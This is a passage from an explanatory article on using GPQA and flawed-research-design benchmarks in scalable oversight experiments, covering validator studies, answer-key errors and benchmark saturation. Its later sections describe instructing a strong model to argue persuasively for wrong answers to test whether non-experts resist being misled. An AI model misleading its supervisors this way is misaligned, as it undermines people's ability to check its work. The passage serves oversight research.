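Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating 59% as a measure of human performance. They deliberately included many pairs that strong models got wrong, and they used the blind choice mainly to make the validators think before seeing the answer. But adjusting for the share of difficult pairs in the full set of 1,858 only raises the figure to about 62%. The two best models picked the original 86% to 88% of the time.

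After choosing, the validators read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and serious enough to matter. Of the 73 who had preferred the tampered design, 46 now agreed that it was worse. As with GPQA's experts, it is hard to tell how many had recognised a mistake and how many had merely accepted a plausible argument. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs in the full set are valid.

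The blind choices still helped predict validators' later judgments. When validators had picked the original, they later judged the pair valid 93% of the time and never called it invalid. When they had picked the tampered design, they judged the pair valid only 63% of the time.

The study also indicates how often the test is at fault when strong models fail. A model passed a pair only if it picked the original whichever design came first. Of the 79 reviewed pairs that three strong models all failed, validators judged 27 (34%) to be invalid or ambiguous, compared with 6 (7%) of the 88 that at least two of the models passed. Any question that several strong models miss is therefore worth checking, but here the answer key was still right about two-thirds of the time.

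### Use in oversight research today

In 2023, GPT-4 scored between the outsiders and the experts, as a sandwiching experiment requires. Today's best models score above both. The top model in Vals AI's results gets only nine Diamond questions wrong, which is too few to compare two oversight methods. On some of those nine, the model may be right and the answer key wrong.

The gap between experts and non-experts remains. A chemist without AI is no better at quantum physics than in 2023, so GPQA questions are still useful if researchers can pair them with an unreliable AI assistant.

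The simplest option is to use an older or smaller model. GPT-4o mini scores 44% on Diamond, between the outsiders and the experts, which gives researchers about 110 wrong answers. These mistakes are also genuine, since researchers didn't instruct the model to make them. But they may be easier to spot than a stronger model's, so a method that works on GPT-4o mini could fail on the systems people need to supervise.

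Researchers can instead instruct a strong model to argue for a wrong answer half the time, as Michael and colleagues did with the single adviser in their experiment. This produces plenty of persuasive wrong arguments and is a good test of whether outsiders can resist a model set up to mislead them, but it is a less realistic test of how they would handle honest mistakes. A model that can answer the question correctly may also avoid slips that would reveal a mistaken model's error. The *FindTheFlaws* team also found that some of GPQA's distractors are hard to defend.

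A third option is to insert a mistake into a correct solution, so that the experimenters know exactly what the supervisor should find. Ebadian and colleagues did something similar with research designs, using AI models as the judges. The models often preferred a flawed design because it sounded more specific or followed common practice. Two of the models became more accurate when told that one design contained a flaw, but real supervisors get no such warning. Real supervisors also rarely have a correct version to compare with, and the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points when they had to rate each design separately.

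The effect of leaked answers on these experiments depends on whether the supervisor is a person or an AI. People are unlikely to have memorised GPQA's answers, so it may be enough to control which websites and AI tools they can use. An AI judge is a bigger problem because it may have learned the answers in training and could reject a wrong argument without identifying the error. Researchers who want to use an AI judge need private questions, or at least a measure of the judge's accuracy before it sees any arguments.

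GPQA is therefore still a reasonable way to test whether people can see through bad arguments on subjects they don't know, but the strongest models make too few mistakes on it to test whether people can catch those models' own errors. That second test would need problems the models still get wrong, with answers that don't depend on experts who know less than the models do. Epoch AI's unsolved maths problems could work, since a program can check the final answer while the non-expert sees only the model's argument for it.
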